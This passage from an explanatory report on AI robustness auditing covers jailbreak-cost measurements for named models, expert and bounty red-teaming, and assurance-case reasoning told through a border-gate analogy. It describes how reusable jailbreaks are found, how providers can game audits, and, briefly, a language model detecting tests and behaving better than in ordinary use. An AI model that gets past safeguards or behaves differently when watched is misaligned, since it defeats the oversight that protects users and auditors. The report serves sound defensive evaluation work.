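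| Damage per success | £1 billion | Expert judgement (weak) |

Large-scale attacks are rare, and people who give up seldom tell anyone, so experts have little to base the last three figures on. If 20 of the 100 novices persisted for 36 weeks and another 20 for 12 weeks, the added risk would be £220 million and the assistant would fail. Doubling the number of attempts would also make it fail. Clymer and colleagues say theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they recommend caution when the conclusion depends on its details.

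The example also assumes that every answer takes another 16 hours. Suppose the testers instead find a reusable attack after 80 hours, and later answers take no extra time. A novice who persists for 36 weeks then has an effectively unguarded assistant for 34 of them. Interpolation between the figures above gives an added risk of about £1.3 billion, almost as much as with no safeguards. To prevent this, the hypothetical developer updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours with newly discovered attacks, so that a reusable attack soon stops working.

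### FAR.AI's tests of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily attackers can find reusable attacks on leading models. The researchers, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the models in July 2026, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested about two weeks earlier. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations, of which they drew 1,000 at random and an experienced tester chose another 500.

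Timm and colleagues tested whether attacks could get answers to 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted an attack as reusable if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per field and continued only if it worked on at least half of them.

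| Model | Reusable attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost per reusable attack found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number that proved reusable. An attacker needs only one reusable attack, but must make sure it is reliable. Allowing for this, and for near-duplicates among the successes, Timm and colleagues estimate a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. The exception is biology, where random search found no reusable attack on either model. All these costs assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

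The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refute any claim that reusable attacks on those models are hard to find. These two weaker models also served as positive controls, because their results show that the attacks can work and that the test can detect when they do. This makes the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more informative, though the safeguards of the weaker models may differ a lot from theirs.

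The automated judging is a weakness because, on 600 answers that people also labelled, the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. A biological attack that always worked would score only 67% if the judges missed a third of its successes, and an attack needs 75% to count. This can't have happened to every attack, since ten expert-guided attacks on the older Grok 4.3 reached 75% in biology. Still, the absence of reusable biological attacks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Misses probably don't explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When people checked 100 answers each from two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no real successes after a second review.

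An attacker can also choose between models. Clymer and colleagues' formula compares a world with the assistant to one that lacks it but still has every other company's assistant. If a determined novice can use Grok 4.5 instead for a few hundred dollars, releasing a well-defended model adds little risk, but the total risk may still be high.

### From no successes to a minimum cost

Timm and colleagues turn the null results into a lower bound on cost with the rule of three. If none of n random attacks is reusable, at most about 3/n of the pool is reusable, at 95% confidence. An attacker who draws from the same pool then has to test at least n/3 attacks on average. If each costs c dollars to test, the average cost of finding a reusable one is at least

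c × n/3

For 1,000 attacks, this means testing at least 334 on average. The published bound is $14,200 for each field, or about $43 per attack tested.

Timm and colleagues describe $14,200 as the least an attacker will have to spend, but it is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a reusable attack. If 0.3% of the pool were reusable, an attacker who spent half that amount would have a 39% chance of finding a reusable attack, and a lucky one could find it on the first try. The bound is also the same in every case without a success, whichever company's prices apply, so it doesn't show that one of these models costs more to break than another. Even this pool could still contain many reusable attacks, since 0.3% of its 100 million combinations is 300,000.

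Expertise reduces the number of attempts needed to find a reusable attack. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were reusable, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratio was about 26. The bound for random search therefore doesn't apply to an expert, although the expert's 500 attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also failed.

The test's biggest limitation is that it used only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Adaptive searches by Nasr and colleagues had already broken defences that resisted fixed attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated method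 that produces reusable attacks on the best-defended systems. The $14,200 figure therefore applies only to an attacker who tries fixed attacks at random from FAR.AI's pool, and one who adapts might pay much less.

### Hours of expert effort

UK AISI's testers adapt their attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found reusable attacks on every system they had tested. Under attack, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The effort required had changed, however. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's biological safeguards with a publicly known attack, and over 7 hours to develop a new attack on another leading system released six months later.

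In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the testing team, reports that the time needed to break a model varies widely with the request and the company. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Attackers also became more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

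Davies calls time a pretty rough metric, and an auditor would need to know what the testers could see. OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of their protections, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. Seven hours with this access could correspond to weeks for an outsider. UK AISI also expects a novice to take far longer, but doesn't report a measured time for novices. The safety case needs that figure or a safe lower limit for it.

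### Bounties and system cards

In a bounty programme, a developer pays outsiders for successful attacks. This attracts a wider range of people than a small test team has and gives them a reason to try hard. According to SC Media, a public programme for Fable 5 received about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a reusable attack, but two attacks worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private programme with 2,000 submissions produced no successful attack.

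The 100,000 attempts averaged only 36 seconds each, and participants presumably changed their attacks after each failure, so an auditor can't treat the attempts as independent trials. The total time is more useful. If participants find reusable attacks at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours means that the rate is at most about three per 1,000 hours, or at least 334 hours per attack, at 95% confidence. But progress is rarely steady, and an expert may make as much progress in an hour as a beginner does in a hundred.

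Developers publish other results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes the following tests of its cyber safeguards by outside organisations:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No reusable attack, 11 possible breaks |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts, some of them automated | No output that could be used in an attack |
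| Gray Swan | Automated attacker, 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on 2 dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

Anthropic reviewed Trajectory Labs' 11 possible breaks and judged one to be work that its policy permits. The other ten each consisted of requests that the policy allows individually. Four of them led to a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic therefore reports that the testers never obtained a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

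This is accurate, but real attackers can also use two models. All 11 attempts are consistent with the claim that Fable 5.1 alone will not produce an exploit, but four are counterexamples to the claim that people with access to Fable 5.1 will not obtain one. Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. An auditor could check whether Fable 5.1 added anything by giving an equally skilled team the same tasks and the same number of hours with only the weaker model, then comparing the results.

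In the card, Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking its safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", which is a claim about how much effort an attack takes. When it announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return, the company had also written that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

In the system card for its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing and repeated checks against attacks found earlier. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI credits this improvement to training the model itself. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, may stop many of the requests that the model doesn't refuse, which could explain why FAR.AI found no reusable attack on GPT-5.6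 Sol. Without these safeguards, someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Only testing the model and the classifiers together would show how often an attack gets past both.

### Unlikely or only costly

Some of these results support the claim that a successful attack is unlikely, but only for attackers who make little effort. If at most 0.3% of FAR.AI's random attacks are reusable against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, somebody who tries ten of them has at most a 3% chance of finding one that is reusable. For more persistent or skilled attackers, the evidence shows at best that a successful attack takes effort.

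| Attacker | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tries ten random attacks from FAR.AI's pool on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes in 1,000 | Unlikely (at most 3%) |
| Does the same to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 and 18 successes in 1,000 | Neither unlikely nor costly (48% and 17%) |
| Spends weeks adapting attacks on Fable 5 | No reusable attack in 1,000 hours of a public bounty | Costly |
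| Expert with detailed knowledge of the safeguards | UK AISI broke every system it had tested by December 2025 | Costly at best |
| Copies a reusable attack that still works | The attack itself | Neither |

None of these tests measured what a well-funded criminal group or a government could do over several months.

A long search for an attack makes success unlikely only if attackers give up before they find one. In the worked example, suppose that finding a reusable attack takes 334 hours, or just over eight working weeks, which is the minimum average suggested by the bounty. Novices who stop after three weeks never find it, but those who persist for 36 weeks have almost 28 weeks left to use it. The added risk is about £640 million a year, more than three times the threshold. The real search could take much longer, especially for a novice. The developer could also detect and block the attack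 within a day, forcing the novice to find another. To claim that misuse is unlikely, the developer therefore needs to measure how quickly it detects and blocks new attacks as well as how many hours they take to find.

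## How is the evidence combined, and when does it expire?

By the end of an audit, the border agency may have a count of failed visits, results from simulated disguises and a record of the light in the hall. These measure different things, so the agency can't simply add them up. Engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, an argument that divides one claim into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. The safety case about misuse of a language model was an assurance case.

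### An argument for the border gate

The claim is still that an attacker with permitted disguises gets through in fewer than 1 in 1,000 visits. It follows if these four sub-claims are all true:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The best disguise the testers found succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 visits | No successes in 2,995 visits | The disguise wore out during the test |
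| No permitted disguise works better | A gradient search on a copy of the model, and a search with simulated disguises | Both searches rely on the similarity score |
| The attacker gets three tries per visit and never sees the score | Attempts to get a fourth try, and a check of every screen and connection | A technician's screen shows the score |
| The gates in use match the one in the test | A comparison of the software files, cameras and lighting | The supplier compressed the model after the test |

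The claim requires all four sub-claims to be true, so doubts about them accumulate. With 90% confidence in each, the auditor can be 66% confident in all four if they are independent, and possibly only 60% if they are not. Another 30,000 visits with the same disguise would hardly help, since they would strengthen only the first sub-claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes sub-claims that are all necessary from alternative evidence for a single claim, such as tests and a formal proof. If one of these alternatives fails, the other still gives some support.

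Engineers call the objections defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a mask that opens the gate five times in 100 visits. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a worn-out disguise. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as 2,995 failures that are genuine but come from last year's software. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) has a similar example, in which engineers rely on an evaluation of an earlier version of their system.

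According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), while an objection to a claim is open, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The team can refute the objection, accept it openly as a remaining doubt, or change the system or the argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the search for objections one of four checks on an argument, along with checks of its logic, its probabilities and the risks that remain.

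The auditor should also record dismissed objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the reason for each dismissal and the assumption behind it. At the gate, the auditor dismissed the €600 silicone mask because the claim covers only disguises under €500. This dismissal holds only while the mask costs at least €500, so somebody has to keep checking its price.

### Two searches, one assumption

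The second sub-claim seems to have strong support, because two different searches found nothing better. But both searches rely on the similarity score, so they will probably miss a printed pattern that doesn't change the score until the pattern is almost complete.

Suppose the auditor initially puts the probability that there is a disguise good enough to refute the claim at 50%. Each search would miss such a disguise 20% of the time. One null result lowers the probability to 17%. If the two searches failed independently, both would miss the disguise 4% of the time, and the second null result would lower the probability to 4%.

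Now suppose that 15% of such disguises give no warning in the score, so both searches miss them, and that the searches fail independently on the rest. Both then miss the disguise about 15% of the time, and the second null result lowers the probability only from 17% to 13%. If the second search were replaced with a cruder one that never uses the score and misses half of all such disguises, a null result would lower the probability from 17% to 9%.

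Combining different kinds of evidence helps less when the same mistake could undermine several of them. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares an argument with two kinds of support to a system that runs two versions of a program in case one fails. The second version helps less if both contain the same mistake. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns against pooling evidence without considering what could make several pieces fail at once.

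For an auditor who can't estimate the overlap, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives a simpler rule that accumulates independent evidence but averages dependent evidence, so two equally strong searches that share an assumption give no more confidence than one. That is slightly too cautious here, but much closer to the truth than treating the searches as independent. To apply the rule, the auditor has to list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and check which ones repeat.

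### A catalogue of audit requirements

How much an argument like this should cover depends partly on professional convention, and auditors of machine-learning systems have few conventions so far. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Two respondents pointed out that no requirement covered models, data and services from other companies, so Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th.

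Owotogbe and colleagues say an audit should define the claim, the system's boundary, the types of disturbance and the operating conditions, and justify whatever it leaves out. The test data must include the relevant people, rare cases and conditions, with enough examples of each for a reliable result. If money or time runs out, the auditor must limit the conclusion to what the tests covered. The catalogue gives no minimum number of tests, so an auditor still needs a statistical calculation to decide whether 600 visits are enough. Under the catalogue, systems should also be checked again at planned intervals and after important changes, including newly reported attack methods. One practitioner objected to reassessing a system after every minor change, and Owotogbe and colleagues agree that the effort should depend on how much the change could affect the claim.

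The 44th requirement would matter at the gate if the supplier had bought its face-recognition model from another company. The auditor would have to find out how a change to that model could affect the gate, and state how any lack of access to the model weakens the conclusion.

The survey is weak evidence that the requirements work. About four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Every requirement got at least 72% agreement, which is unsurprising for proposals such as checking data quality. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the catalogue in real audits. They suggest having several auditors use it to assess the same system, to see whether they reach similar conclusions. For now, the catalogue is best used as a checklist for finding gaps in an argument.

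### How a bad model can pass an audit

All this assumes that the auditor has tested the system people will use. A dishonest provider can make a system look better in tests than it is in ordinary use, and researchers have studied two ways of doing so. Their experiments concern accuracy, fairness and privacy, not resistance to attack, but the same methods could affect an attack test.

A provider can undermine an audit by preparing its model for the audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines audits in which the provider keeps its model secret. The provider first makes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the model but prevents the provider from swapping it later. The provider then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that the committed model performs well enough on the audit data, without revealing anything else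 about the model. These audits are vulnerable because the provider may see the audit data before making the commitment.

An insurer that wants to refuse as many claims as possible could put the auditor's examples into its training data with the right decisions, surround each one with near-copies labelled "refuse", and train a decision tree in the normal way. The tree would get every audit example right and refuse almost everything else. In their experiments, Luck and colleagues also reversed the labels on the rest of the training data. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data often missed the manipulation. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable, some only if the auditor uses public data.

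The cryptographic proofs in these attacks were valid, but they covered the wrong examples. Luck and colleagues therefore have the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh data. With a maximum acceptable error rate of 5%, the auditor can draw 10,000 examples and pass the model if it gets at most 7% of them wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor can't reuse the examples once the provider has seen them. Similarly, the testers at the gate would need new disguises for each audit.

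The other way is to give the auditor answers that other users don't get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies a platform that treats two groups unequally but changes its answers to the auditor until the groups appear equal. The paper proves that a platform that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

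Their countermeasure is a private set of examples for which the auditor knows the right answers. Changing answers to make the groups look equal usually adds errors, so the auditor suspects a platform that makes too many. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, platforms could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups. When the task was to recognise smiles, the difference they could hide fell towards zero as the auditor asked more questions, up to 5,000, because honest models make few mistakes on that task and the extra errors stood out. In the other cases, some unfairness remained hidden even after 5,000 questions.

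Another countermeasure hides the auditor's questions from the provider. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) starts by calculating how likely an auditor is to catch a provider changing its answers. In an audit of 400 questions, half about each group, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups by changing only two answers. If the auditor already knows the provider's real answers to five of the questions, and the provider has a 20% chance of recognising each of those five, the chance of catching a changed answer is only about 2%.

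Godinot and colleagues instead make the provider answer, say, 2,000 questions. The auditor reads 400 answers through a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones were read. By their formula, changing about 220 answers would be enough for the provider to be 95% sure of passing, and the chance of detection would rise to about 37%. Fewer changes might also work, so the real chance of detection may be lower. In their calculations for three real datasets, hiding which answers were read often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small when one group made up only 8% of the data.

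Such manipulation has reportedly happened in practice. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than the platform carried.

A gate supplier could do something similar by raising the similarity threshold whenever testers are in the building. More disguises would then fail, but the gate would also reject more honest travellers. The auditor can check for this by comparing how often the gate rejects honest travellers on test days and on other days, and by sending some testers unannounced. A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use, even if its provider is honest.

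### What ends the validity of evidence

Even honest evidence applies only to a particular system at a particular time. Different changes affect different parts of the argument:

| Change | What no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or compresses the model | Test results and proofs for the old model | The search, the long run of visits and any proofs |
| The airport installs new lamps or cameras | Success rates measured under the old conditions | Visits with the best disguises |
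| Somebody invents a new kind of disguise | The sub-claim that no permitted disguise works better | The search, then a long run with the new disguise |
| A cheaper way to make masks appears | The reason for dismissing expensive masks | Visits with masks that now cost less than €500 |

The last two changes can make the claim false even if nobody changes the gate. If the price of the €600 mask falls to €450, an attack that succeeds in one visit out of three comes within the agreed limits. The 2,995 visits remain good evidence about the disguise the testers wore, but that is no longer the best disguise within those limits. A mathematical proof that covers every pixel change of up to 8 steps remains valid when someone discovers a new way of finding such changes, though retraining the model can invalidate it.

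Moving a gate to another airport also counts as a change. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) rules out using evidence from one deployment to support a claim about another. An auditor may find this too strict for two identical gates, but would have to show that the second airport's lighting, cameras and staffing match the first's.

Certificates usually have an expiry date to account for change. Under the 2021 terms that Winter and colleagues describe, TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate lasts three years, with a monitoring audit every year or after major changes to the application. The developer may not alter the certified model without a follow-up audit, which is usually shorter than the first.

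These terms deal well with the developer's changes, but new attacks don't trigger an audit. If an attack appears at a random point in the year, the next yearly visit will be six months away on average. The ban on alterations could also discourage repairs, because a supplier that retrains its model to stop a new disguise needs another audit, while one that does nothing can keep its certificate until the next visit.

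Fixed terms still have advantages, because everybody knows when the certificate ends and a yearly visit may reveal unreported changes. Three years may also be reasonable for the low-risk applications that the 2021 catalogue covers, such as detecting scratches on factory parts. For a system with determined attackers, the certificate should end by the fixed date at the latest, and the parties also need a list of events that suspend it earlier, such as a published attack on the same model or a fall in the price of masks.

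*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence and changes that people manage. Some systems change too quickly to meet those assumptions. If a supplier used AI tools to retrain the gate's model every night, the auditor's results would be out of date the next morning. The auditor would instead have to certify an automatic test that each new version must pass, and check that nobody can bypass it.

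### Evidence from operation

Once the gates are in use, the operator can collect evidence that no audit could provide, because real attackers try things that testers didn't think of. Owotogbe and colleagues ask operators to set thresholds for unusual behaviour in advance and to record inputs, outputs, model versions, settings and failures. With these records, an investigator who finds an impostor can work out which software version let them in and look for earlier visits in the same disguise. Owotogbe and colleagues add that operators should check automatic alerts before treating them as evidence that robustness has declined, since a dirty lens could also cause a run of strange scores.

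An absence of reported attacks is much less informative, because it can have several causes, such as few or no attempts. For example, Airport A's gate admits one attacker in five but faces only two a year, so it has a 64% chance of admitting no impostors in a given year.

Successful impostors may also go unnoticed. If each one has a 10% chance of being discovered and reported, a year without reports rules out more than 28 successful impostors at 95% confidence. If the chance is 1%, it can't rule out even 298. The agency could estimate this chance by letting disguised testers through the gate without telling the officers, and counting how many are reported. Real impostors have more reason to avoid attention, so the estimate would probably be too high.

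Continued testing is more informative because the agency knows how many attacks there were. At 40 visits a day, the testers could make 250 unannounced visits a month in about six working days. If a software update raised the best disguise's success rate to 1 in 50, they would have a 99% chance of getting through at least once in the next month. If the rate rose only to 1 in 500, the chance would be 39%, so they might need several months to notice. A year of testing would give 3,000 visits. If none succeeded and the gate did not change during the year, that would be just enough to support the limit of 1 in 1,000 again. The testers would also need time to look for new disguises, because they can't find a better one by repeating an old one.

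Operators of the same gate model can help one another by sharing incident records. A year without incidents at one airport is weak evidence about another, where there may be more attackers or poorer light. But if a printed pattern opens a gate in one country, every airport with that gate model has a reason to test the pattern immediately, even if its certificate is still valid.
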